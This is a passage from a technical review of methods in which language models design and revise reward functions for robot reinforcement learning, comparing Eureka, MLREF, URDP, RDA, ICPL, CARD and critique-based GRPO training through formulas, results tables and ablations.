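The benefit of the full feedback may not have come entirely from the component values, however. The feedback also contains episode lengths and the reading rules. If the ablation left only the task score, as Ma and colleagues describe it, it removed those as well. A reminder to check each component's scale might improve a reward even without any numbers.

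For this experiment, Ma and colleagues took the mean over independent searches, reasoning that it better reflects changes in the model's behaviour, whereas elsewhere they report the best search. Someone who runs five searches and keeps the best reward might lose less than 28.6% by leaving the components out, since one lucky search can make up for four poor ones. Ma and colleagues also mention limiting scores to between 0 and 3 only in connection with the 52% figure. If they did not apply that limit to the ablation, a few tasks with very high scores could account for much of the drop.

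The ablation also used only one language model, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and included none of the 20 two-handed tasks. Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested changes to their own system on three tasks and found that removing the reflection steps reduced performance most consistently. But their language model still received the raw training feedback, so they measured the value of a written analysis, not of the record itself. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which comes closer to repeating Eureka's test, only a few design choices clearly helped, and feedback on individual components was not one of them.

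## The view that credit should be calculated, with the language model as adviser

A language model that revises a reward has to choose the reward's components and set the weights and other constants. Several research groups think language models choose components well but set constants badly, so they let the model write the components and use ordinary numerical methods to calculate the weights.

### The case against leaving the numbers to the model

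In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that performance got worse during Eureka's search on 23% of the Isaac tasks. This figure presumably counts runs or rounds, since there are only nine such tasks. In 75% of these cases, the language model had changed only the weights and similar constants. On the humanoid task, it kept switching between a few settings and never converged. Such switching is likely because Eureka's prompts leave out earlier rounds.

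The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later revisions mainly adjust coefficients. If three-quarters of all edits change only numbers, three-quarters of the bad edits will too, even if such edits are no riskier than others.

Liu and colleagues object instead that Eureka's language model writes a whole new program in each round, so it can lose or damage a working component while fixing another. When they ran Eureka on a two-handed catching task, performance fell sharply after a strong first round. The search can still return the best reward from any round, so such a fall only wastes training runs.

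A method can preserve good work without assigning credit to components. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a search tree with its training feedback. Its language model can return to an old reward, adjust its weights or combine it with parts of other high-scoring rewards. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best whole rewards for the same purpose. But in RF-Agent the language model still judges which parts were good. Liu and colleagues want each component to have its own record of credit that carries over from one reward to the next.

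### MLREF's pool of modules

MLREF stores reward components as modules, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. For each training run, a program assembles a new reward function from the pool of modules.

1. Analyse. The language model describes what success looks like and how a policy might seem to make progress without ever succeeding. It also lists the simulator variables that a reward could use.
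2. Write. It specifies four to six modules and then writes the code for each one separately. It does this three times in parallel, which gives three variants of the pool.
3. Train. For each variant, the program selects up to five modules, sets their weights and trains a policy on the resulting reward.
4. Merge. The program discards any variant that scores more than a set margin below the best result so far, and collects the modules from the others. Where two variants have a module of the same name, it keeps the better-performing version.
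5. Roll back. If every variant falls below the margin, the program restores the previous pool.
6. Revise. The language model compares the latest results with the best earlier ones, including any failed attempt, and plans changes. It can add a module, delete one, modify a module's code, or rewrite both the code and the description. It gives a reason for each change and writes the code in a separate step. Training then starts again.

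Liu and colleagues run three searches of nine rounds each per task and keep the best reward. This takes 81 training runs, compared with 80 for Eureka.

Some of these changes improve on Eureka's feedback without calculating anything. The language model now receives two training records side by side, so it can compare results before and after an edit. The zero-success rule is also milder. The model must now consider removing misleading modules and adding better ones, but it no longer has to do a complete rewrite.

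The merge step is imprecise because training scores a whole reward rather than each module. The "better-performing" version of a module is presumably the one from the higher-scoring variant, so a poor version could be chosen because the modules around it were good.

### How MLREF calculates credit

Each module has two credit scores. Liu and colleagues call the first LLM credit. The language model picks modules and proposes weights of zero or more, and the program divides each weight by their sum. Modules the model did not pick get zero.

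The second, correlation credit, measures whether a module's reward moved together with task performance during the previous training run. Let pₜ be the performance at step t and rₜ the module's reward. The program first smooths both series by averaging over a window of 30 steps:

Pₜ = (1/30) Σᵢ pₜ₊ᵢ and Rₜ = (1/30) Σᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, for i = 0 to 29

It then computes how much each smoothed series changes over the next 30 steps:

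ΔPₜ = Pₜ₊₃₀ − Pₜ and ΔRₜ = Rₜ₊₃₀ − Rₜ

These differences are useful because most curves drift upwards during training, and two rising curves correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The differences correlate well only if the two curves speed up and slow down at similar times.

The program next computes Pearson correlations, which run from −1 (the series move in exactly opposite ways) to 1 (they move together). Better behaviour may take time to affect the score, so it compares the module's reward with performance ℓ steps later:

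corr_ℓ(P, R) = Cov(Pₜ₊ℓ, Rₜ) / (σ(Pₜ₊ℓ) · σ(Rₜ))

Here Cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The program tries every lag ℓ from 0 to 10 and keeps the highest correlation, which gives each module 11 chances to look good. It does the same for the differences and averages the two results:

c = 0.5 · max corr_ℓ(P, R) + 0.5 · max corr_ℓ(ΔP, ΔR)

To stop credit from jumping between rounds, the program keeps a moving average of both kinds of credit. Both averages start at zero, and each new value counts for 70%:

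c̃ ← 0.7c + 0.3c̃

A module with a correlation of 0.9 in two successive rounds would therefore have credit of 0.63 after the first and 0.82 after the second.

The two credits then need a common scale. The program divides each module's LLM credit by the total for the pool. For correlation credit, which can be negative, it uses a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The final score sᵢ of module i is the average of the two shares:

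sᵢ = 0.5 · c̃ᵢ(LLM) / Σⱼ c̃ⱼ(LLM) + 0.5 · exp(c̃ᵢ(corr)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c̃ⱼ(corr)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax favours the highest value. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.25.

Finally, the program adds a bonus for modules that it has seldom tried:

uᵢ = sᵢ + 0.2 · √ln(U + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the program has selected module i, and U is the total number of selections across all modules in the pool. When U is 10, the bonus is 0.31 for a module the program has never selected and 0.06 for one it has selected four times. The program puts the five modules with the highest uᵢ into the reward and weights them by sᵢ, so the bonus affects selection but not weight. The bonus makes little difference in the first round, when the pool has at most six modules.

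### A small case

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer. Module A rewards it for approaching the handle, and module B rewards it for moving gently. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has four measurements and no smoothing, differences, lags or moving averages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Module A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Module B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

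Subtracting each row's mean and summing the products gives

corr(A) = 0.31 / √(0.3875 × 0.3) ≈ 0.91

corr(B) = −0.1025 / √(0.3875 × 0.0275) ≈ −0.99

At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these correlations into shares of 0.87 and 0.13, so module B keeps a positive share although its correlation is almost as negative as possible. At MLREF's setting of 0.25, B's share falls to about 0.0005. But if the language model rates the two modules equally, averaging in its credit brings the final weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

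A softmax share is never zero or negative, so the calculation can't turn a reward into a penalty. B stays in the reward unless the language model deletes it or five other modules rank higher. Keeping B could well be right here, because an arm has to move to open a drawer and so earns less for gentleness as it succeeds. But the correlation could be the same if B were holding the arm back.

The formula also fails when the success rate is zero throughout a run. The standard deviation of the success rate is then zero too, so the correlation is undefined for every module. Any default value the program substitutes gives no reason to prefer one module to another, so the choice depends on the language model's opinion. On a task with a pass-or-fail score, the calculation therefore can't help the designer find the fault after a complete failure, when the designer most needs to find it.

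Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If module A's output were a thousand times larger, its correlation and weight would stay the same, but it would contribute a thousand times as much reward. MLREF therefore still relies on instructing the language model to rescale oversized components.

### Results on 17 tasks

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They trained five policies from scratch on each final reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the task score, with the best mean in bold. They call the first seven tasks locomotion, although these include two robot hands and a cabinet.

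| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro Hand | 25.48 ± 1.27 | 27.41 ± 1.90 | **28.89 ± 1.36** |
| Ant | 12.35 ± 1.29 | 12.34 ± 0.70 | **12.47 ± 0.30** |
| Anymal | **−0.0057 ± 0.0021** | −0.0064 ± 0.0010 | −0.0073 ± 0.0019 |
| Franka Cabinet | 0.397 ± 0.202 | 0.701 ± 0.200 | **0.997 ± 0.006** |
| Humanoid | **7.95 ± 0.87** | 5.56 ± 1.63 | 7.40 ± 1.12 |
| Quadcopter | −0.042 ± 0.007 | −0.277 ± 0.485 | **−0.040 ± 0.011** |
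| Shadow Hand | **17.11 ± 2.17** | 16.53 ± 1.65 | 11.75 ± 9.69 |
| Block Stack | 0.116 ± 0.050 | 0.139 ± 0.096 | **0.313 ± 0.244** |
| Bottle Cap | **0.994 ± 0.004** | 0.992 ± 0.010 | 0.987 ± 0.012 |
| Catch Abreast | **0.718 ± 0.066** | 0.657 ± 0.047 | 0.644 ± 0.059 |
| Catch Underarm | **0.910 ± 0.010** | 0.909 ± 0.016 | 0.871 ± 0.033 |
| Door Close Outward | 0.266 ± 0.129 | **0.415 ± 0.265** | 0.256 ± 0.084 |
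| Grasp and Place | **0.710 ± 0.345** | 0.182 ± 0.130 | 0.475 ± 0.040 |
| Kettle | 0.441 ± 0.376 | **1.000 ± 0.000** | 0.901 ± 0.198 |
| Lift Underarm | 0.569 ± 0.465 | 0.512 ± 0.394 | **0.930 ± 0.022** |
| Over | 0.968 ± 0.007 | **0.985 ± 0.002** | 0.966 ± 0.011 |
| Swing Cup | **0.945 ± 0.093** | 0.721 ± 0.363 | 0.736 ± 0.294 |

On average, MLREF beat the better of the two baselines by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. But it had the best mean on only four of the seven locomotion tasks and two of the ten manipulation tasks. Eureka had the best mean on eight of the 17 tasks, more than either newer method.

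A few tasks account for most of MLREF's average gain. The locomotion figure is an average of normalised scores, and since MLREF's is 3.288, Liu and colleagues can't have capped each task at 3 as Ma and colleagues did. Without that cap, the cabinet task can dominate the average, because Eureka's published reward scored 11.98 on it. If the baselines were similar here, MLREF's lead over RF-Agent on the cabinet task would account for at least three-quarters of its total locomotion lead. In manipulation, leaving out just the kettle task puts Eureka slightly ahead of MLREF, at 0.688 to 0.686.

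Each standard deviation comes from five policies trained on a single reward, so it measures how reliably that reward works. It doesn't include the luck of the search, which might find a much better or worse reward if run again.

Liu and colleagues also claim that MLREF improves more steadily from round to round. They plot the best score in each round, which for MLREF means the best of nine candidates from three independent searches. One search can go badly wrong in a round without affecting the curve if another does well. Eureka's curve shows the best of 16 candidates that all start from the same prompt, so a misleading record can make all of them worse. One of the two tasks they cite as examples of MLREF's stability is the Shadow Hand, yet MLREF's final reward trained least reliably on that task.

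### Removing parts of MLREF

An ablation on three tasks comes closer to testing the calculation itself. The last column shows the average share of full MLREF's score that each version kept.

| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLREF | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 100% |
| No pool | 11.51 ± 0.64 | 0.085 ± 0.040 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 73.2% |
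| No weight optimisation | 11.68 ± 1.14 | 0.044 ± 0.025 | 0.829 ± 0.338 | 63.9% |
| No reflection | 9.58 ± 0.55 | 0.057 ± 0.032 | 0.639 ± 0.401 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o as the language model | 10.77 ± 1.95 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.041 ± 0.027 | 40.9% |

When the language model chose both the modules and their weights, without weight optimisation, the average score fell by about 36%. Most of that fall came from block stacking, where the full system's score varied widely between policies. On the other two tasks, this version kept 89% of the full system's score on average.

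The change removed the moving averages and the exploration bonus as well as the correlations. If the model's main fault is that its weights vary too much between rounds, averaging its proposals might fix much of that, but Liu and colleagues did not test this separately. The version without a pool wrote complete rewards as Eureka does, so it presumably had no calculated module weights either. It still did better on average than the version that kept the pool and removed only the calculation.

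In MLREF, switching to a weaker language model hurt performance the most, followed by removing the model's written reflections. The adviser therefore seems to matter at least as much as the calculation in this method.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on all three tasks, the full system's highest-scoring reward during the search remained the best in final testing, whereas the reduced versions often chose rewards that scored well only during the search.

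### Credit split equally across past rewards

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses much simpler arithmetic. It assigns credit to the variables that a reward reads from the simulator, such as the position of a handle. A table lists every available variable, how many past rewards have used it, and how much success it has been credited with. A program calculates this credit by dividing each reward's success rate equally among the variables that the reward used.

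Suppose one reward uses the positions of the handle and gripper and succeeds 60% of the time. A second reward also uses joint speed and has the same success rate. If each success rate is split equally among the reward's variables, the two positions get 0.3 each from the first reward and 0.2 each from the second. Joint speed also gets 0.2, although adding it didn't change the success rate. With enough rewards, a table of these credits may show which variables tend to appear in good rewards, but it can't separate the effects of variables that always appear together.

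The table gives the language model a compact record of the whole search, which Eureka's prompt lacks. The model is meant to favour variables with high credit and few uses, much as MLREF's bonus does. It chooses new variables in odd-numbered rounds, or whenever the best success rate is below a threshold. Otherwise it keeps the variables and changes the formulas that use them, so that the candidates in a round are easier to compare. Until a reward passes the threshold, the prompt shows only a shortened version of its code, because Heng and colleagues think a mediocre example encourages the model to repeat it.

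### Searching for weights by training

Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, calculates weights without assigning credit to components. A language model writes the components in an outer loop, and a numerical search tunes their weights in an inner loop.

The inner loop uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which each trial is expensive. A statistical model predicts the task score for weights that nobody has tried yet, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks the weights θ with the highest expected improvement,

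EI(θ) = E[ max(0, f(θ) − y*) ]

where f(θ) is the uncertain predicted score and y* is the best score so far. It trains a policy with those weights, adds the result to its data and repeats. URDP therefore finds out what a weight does by changing it and training again, whereas MLREF infers a module's value from one run in which the weights stayed fixed.

URDP saves training runs by checking how often the language model proposes each component. A component's uncertainty is 1 minus the share of sampled rewards that contain a near-identical one. If 12 of 16 rewards include a similar distance term, its uncertainty is 0.25, and a term that appears only once scores 0.94. The program drops duplicate rewards before training and allows more tuning runs for unusual ones. Within those runs, it multiplies the expected improvement by

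exp(−Σₘ Uₘ(θₘ − θₘ*)²)

where Uₘ is the uncertainty of component m and θₘ* is its best weight so far. This keeps the search close to the best weights found, especially for unusual components.

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks from three benchmarks, with an equal number of training runs for each method.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure | Human reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
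| Isaac | 9 | Normalised score | 1.000 | 1.607 | 3.424 |
| Two-handed tasks | 20 | Success rate | 0.459 | 0.466 | 0.675 |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | Success rate | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.792 |

They describe the Isaac gain over Eureka as 132%, but these averages give 113%. They also say URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best performance. That figure weights the three benchmarks equally, and weighting them by their number of tasks gives about 61%.

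The URDP ablation is the most direct test of whether a language model should set the weights. It kept the two loops but replaced the Bayesian search with a language model that tuned the weights from Eureka-style prompts. With the same number of training runs, the language model did worse on the six tasks plotted. This supports using a numerical search for the weights, but it doesn't show that a designer needs a credit score for each component, because the search uses only the task score. The language model in URDP's outer loop does receive each component's mean, maximum and minimum before it revises the components.

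### Fitting the constants to comparisons

Training a policy for every set of weights takes a lot of computation. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a reward's constants to judgements about short stretches of behaviour. The system keeps a population of rewards, which a language model edits, and a crossover step swaps modules between them. The language model also writes several "critic" functions, small programs that compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one.

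The critics' votes become training labels for preference learning. In its usual form, this treats the probability that stretch 1 is better than stretch 2 as

1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches. A program then adjusts the constants until the reward gives higher totals to the stretches that the critics preferred. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier system that also corrected a reward's parameters numerically when its rankings of behaviour were wrong. Policies trained with the updated rewards did consistently better than those trained with fixed ones.

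According to the general-audience summary of *R\**, the method learns faster and reaches higher final success than Eureka on eight robot tasks, and it accepts a label if at least three of its five critics agree. If every critic has to choose one of the two stretches, this rule rejects nothing, because one stretch always gets at least three of the five votes. The rule filters out doubtful cases only if critics can abstain or declare a tie. The same language model writes all five critics, so they may share a mistake about what good behaviour looks like, and the fitting step would then build that mistake into the reward.

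## The view that the model must also be told what the policy did

A component record shows how much reward a policy collected, but not what the policy did to earn it. Very different behaviours can produce the same record, so some researchers also give the language model pictures of the behaviour, measurements from single episodes or a person's opinion.

Suppose a humanoid robot has to move a package to a target, and one reward component rises from 0 at the package's starting point to 1 at the target. If the robot pushes the package at a steady speed for 100 steps, this component averages 0.5. If the robot stands still for 50 steps and then throws the package onto the target, the component is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, which also averages 0.5. Averaging over many robots hides differences too. A grip component averages 0.5 if every robot grips half as firmly as it should, or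 if half the robots grip perfectly and the rest never touch the object.

A designer could tell pushing from throwing by logging how long the hands touch the package, but would have to think of throwing first to know to add that measurement. Anyone watching a video would notice the throwing at once.

### Subtasks and pictures in RDA

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward written by Eureka led a simulated humanoid to throw a package it was supposed to push gently. The benchmark counts any package within 10 cm of the target as a success, so the throw passed. Their own system, RDA, has a VLM examine the policy's behaviour:

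1. Divide. The VLM, GPT-5, splits the written instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven, including walking behind the box and placing both hands on it.
2. Write. GPT-5 writes several candidate rewards, using the subtasks as a guide to the components. It scales each component to between 0 and 1 before weighting it.
3. Train. The system trains a policy on each reward. After the first round, training can start from the best policy of the previous round.
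4. Watch. The system records three episodes per policy. GPT-5 receives images from each episode, the reward code and the component values at each step. For every subtask it describes the behaviour and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. Select. The system averages these scores and keeps the reward with the highest average.
6. Revise. GPT-5 may reword one subtask if the old wording allowed the wrong behaviour. It then changes the reward to fix the main failure.

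In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5, citing both the images and a low hand-contact component (0.14 at step 35). It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.6 and the right hand's is 0, the robot now gets no reward for moving the box.

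The code computes "contact" from the distance between each hand and a point on the back of the box, so it measures nearness rather than touch. A robot that leans on the box with both hands near that point could still collect most of the reward. The component values would not show that the robot was leaning, but the images might.

In another published example, a robot arm carried a charger to a socket and then hovered in front of it. GPT-5's analysis attributed this to the reward for being near the socket, which had levelled off at about 0.72 and left little incentive to push further. This diagnosis relies heavily on component values. The revision notes printed with it describe a different fault, in which the arm turned the charger to the right angle in mid-air without bringing it to the socket. The notes and the analysis may belong to different candidate rewards, so the example is weak evidence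 that the analysis led to the edit.

### RDA against Eureka

Lee and colleagues compared the two systems on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Both systems used GPT-5, the same number of candidate rewards and the same training budget. They measured success as the share of test episodes that passed the benchmark's own check. To measure alignment, they used another VLM, GPT-4.1, to rate how well the behaviour in videos matched the instruction.

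| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA has little advantage over Eureka in success. Its ManiSkill lead of 0.03 probably comes entirely from the charger task, which only RDA solved. Going from 0 to 1 on one of the 12 tasks adds 0.08 to the average, so Eureka probably did slightly better on the other 11.

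The case for RDA therefore rests on its gain in alignment, especially on the humanoid tasks. Some of that gain may come from selecting rewards by a VLM's rating of behaviour, since a second VLM then grades the result in a similar way. Eureka normally selects by the task score, which a policy can satisfy by throwing a package. Selecting by visual rating might improve alignment even if the model never read a description of what the policy did.

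The alignment scores also need some caution. Lee and colleagues say they divide ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

They also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, using only the charger and package tasks.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
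| Also analyses episodes | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Episode analysis made by far the largest difference, but this step gave GPT-5 step-by-step component values for single episodes as well as images. GPT-5 was also instructed to look for components that overshadow others, are too small or have levelled off. The version of Eureka in this comparison had no such instructions, and also lacked the original Eureka's rules for reading a component record. The selection rule presumably changed at this step as well. No version included all of these changes without the images, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the visual description.

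The benefit of subtasks is less certain because, with two tasks and three random seeds for each, a single failed run could account for the 0.17 difference in success.

Watching the policy also cannot replace trying many rewards. When RDA wrote only one reward per round, its success fell to 0.20, compared with 0.50 for Eureka with its full number of candidates. Some faults also persisted despite the visual feedback. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Lee and colleagues list such conflicts between early and late subtasks as an unsolved problem.

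### Text from a person

Ma and colleagues had already tried a version of Eureka with human feedback on the task of making a humanoid run. A person watched the policy and wrote feedback that replaced the component record, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

The person first reported that the robot moved by squat jumps. GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The legs then alternated, but the torso was so low that the person called the result a "duck walk". After GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso, the robot hopped on one foot. A robot can move forward quickly in any of these ways, so a score based on speed would not have revealed them.

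The fourth message was about the code. The person asked GPT-4 to restore the penalty for a low torso, which it had dropped while trying to stop the hopping. Eureka's prompts lack a memory of earlier rounds, so the person was supplying it. Ma and colleagues kept the feedback colloquial so that giving it would not require expertise, but someone who had only watched the videos could not have written this message.

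Watching the policy also did not reveal that one component, a penalty, did not work. GPT-4's code for it detects feet off the ground by checking whether two of the robot's 108 observations are zero. In the environment code, those two are joint forces, and the force-sensor readings come later in the list. The penalty therefore probably did almost nothing, yet GPT-4 kept it in the next two rewards. A component record would probably have shown it as a flat line near zero. Here the record and the description would have exposed different faults, which is a reason to provide both.

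Finally, Ma and colleagues showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with human feedback and one of the policy trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower. All 20 students compared the same two policies, and Eureka had chosen the automatic reward for speed alone. The experiment shows that a person's comments can convey what a speed score leaves out, but not how reliably they do so.

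### Choosing the best and worst video

*ICPL* (2025), by Yu, Tan and colleagues, describes a system that requires less from the person. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. The person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives both rewards with their component values, so it can compare how the same kinds of component behaved in a good and a bad run. It also receives the component records of earlier winners and another language model's summary of how each winner differed from the previous one, but never a task score.

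Yu and colleagues measure human effort by the number of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

The first experiments simulated the person by using the task score to choose the best and worst rewards. The results were close to those of Eureka with six rewards per round, for example 12.04 against Eureka's 10.86 for a running ant and 25.03 against 25.25 for a robot hand. This suggests that a ranking can replace the numerical score in the prompt. Nobody watched the behaviour in these experiments, so they do not test the value of watching it.

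It is also unclear whether including the bad reward helps. Yu and colleagues tested two reduced versions that differ only in whether the model receives it. Scores without it were better on four of nine tasks, worse on three and equal on two, and results varied widely between runs.

Five volunteers then made the choices on five of the tasks. The table compares their results with those of the simulated choices and of a version that wrote the same number of rewards without feedback. Higher values are better throughout.

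| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Human choices did better than no feedback on every task, but the margins on the humanoid and the Allegro Hand are too small to mean much. A newer language model may also explain part of the gain. The human trials used GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores presumably come from GPT-4, because they are the same scores that Yu and colleagues report beside the simulated trials, which used GPT-4.

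People have a clearer role when a task has no good score. Yu and colleagues wanted a humanoid to jump like a person. Most rewards produced a robot that raised one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the score measures only distance from the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground, a promising movement that a simple height score would have rejected. Later policies bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback.

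### Testing a reward on recorded episodes

A system can also report behaviour as text, without images or human judges. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, CARD, in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. After a training run, CARD takes the episodes with the highest and lowest returns and lists the total reward, the component values and observations such as positions at regular intervals. A reader can then follow what happened in a single attempt, which an average over many attempts would hide.

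Before training on a revised reward, CARD checks how it ranks recorded successes and failures. In its strict form, the test requires

lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures

CARD accepts a reward if its ranking accuracy is above 80%. Otherwise, it skips the training run and sends the language model the accuracy and details of two episodes.

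Sun and colleagues use the average reward per step because many environments end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds. Suppose a robot succeeds after 50 steps and earns 1 per step, for a total of 50. A failed episode lasts 200 steps and earns 0.4 per step, for a total of 80. The failure has a higher total but a lower average, so CARD accepts the reward function.

The policy, however, learns from the total reward. Without discounting, it earns more in this example by staying near the goal than by finishing, so a reward can pass the test and still discourage success. A large bonus for finishing would solve the problem. On a task where a robot arm had to unlock a door, the language model added such a bonus after receiving the ranking feedback, and the success rate rose sharply. The same revision also changed the grip component and removed the rotation component, so the bonus may not explain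 all of the improvement.

The test also needs at least one recorded success, so it cannot help when every episode has failed. It takes the labels "success" and "failure" from the environment, so a thrown package would count as a success.

CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten of 12 robot-arm tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens (units of text) per search, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, though each figure averages only one search per task. Sun and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks and report significant drops in performance. The text about single episodes contains component values as well as observations, so removing this text does not show whether losing the information about behaviour caused the drop.

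### How much a judge can see

RDA and ICPL depend on a judge who can tell from images how well a policy performed, which people sometimes cannot do. Yu and colleagues left a four-legged robot out of their human trials because people could not tell from the videos whether it was following its randomly changing speed commands.

Lee and colleagues list the VLM's imperfect fine-grained visual reasoning and limited context length among RDA's weaknesses. GPT-5 receives 20 images per query, while a humanoid episode can last 500 steps, so a brief slip or shove may fall between two images.

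A viewer who disagrees with the benchmark can have a good reason. For example, a viewer might give a thrown package a low rating because throwing could damage the contents. But when a task requires a certain force or speed, the simulator can measure it directly, while a viewer has to guess.

This matters for RDA because the evidence that it improves alignment consists of ratings made from video. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 for the feedback and GPT-4.1 for the ratings to reduce bias between the two. The two VLMs may still overlook the same things, so having people check the ratings would help.

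Yu and colleagues plan to explore combining human preferences with partly defined metrics. For the four-legged robot, that could mean showing the judge the robot's measured speed as well as the video. RDA already does something similar by showing GPT-5 the component values. But those values depend on the reward's own formulas, and in the package task the formula for contact measured only distance. Raw measurements avoid that problem, but someone still has to choose which ones to include, and the running humanoid has 108 observations at every step.

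## The view that feedback should go to the policy itself

A policy that is a language model can take feedback directly, without a designer having to rewrite the reward. Some researchers train such models on written critiques of their answers. Others keep the feedback numerical but process the reward components separately before adding them up.

These researchers work in a different setting from Eureka's and do not present their methods as rivals to it. They write the reward function before training and keep it fixed. Their tasks include logic puzzles, mathematics, coding and reading product listings. The problem is similar, though, because a single score for an answer with several parts doesn't show which part to change.

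### How GRPO scores an answer

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives answer j a reward rⱼ. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Aⱼ is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token of the answer more likely if Aⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

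GRPO therefore assigns credit imprecisely in two ways. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers. And when a reward has several components, practitioners usually add them up first, so only the total enters the formula.

### Training on critiques

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas a critique can name the mistake. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study how to use critiques that are available in training but not afterwards, when people want a good answer at the first attempt. Each round of training has three steps:

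1. The model answers a question x₀, and the answer receives a reward.
2. A much larger language model reads the question and the answer and writes a critique of under 200 words.
3. The model receives the question, its first answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer y₁, which also receives a reward.

The simplest approach is to apply GRPO to both the model's first answer and its revised answer after a critique. This mostly taught the model to use critiques well. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always lie, 64% of its revised answers were correct, compared with only 35% of its first answers. A model trained without critiques got 37% of its first answers right.

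Song and colleagues' first remedy is self-distillation. It trains the model to produce the revised answer from the original question alone, as if there had been no critique. The update follows

A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the change to the network that would make y₁ a more likely response to x₀. The model with the critique in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

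The advantage A(y₁) is the revised answer's reward minus a baseline. The obvious baseline is the average reward of the group's revised answers, as in GRPO, but it removes the learning signal just when the critiques work well. If each revision succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N revisions earn the same reward is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

In Song and colleagues' groups of eight, the chance that all the revisions are right is 66% when p is 0.95 and 92% when p is 0.99. Every advantage is then zero, even though the model may still get the question wrong at the first attempt. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers were right and all eight revisions are right, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With this baseline, if all the revisions are right, the advantages are zero only when all the first answers were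 right too.

Strictly, the update should also correct for the model having written y₁ with a critique in its context. The correction multiplies each update by the ratio of y₁'s probability without the critique to its probability with it. On a set of competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio for a whole answer averaged 142, a factor of roughly 10⁶². Song and colleagues leave the correction out. This biases the update, but training was more stable and the results were better without it.

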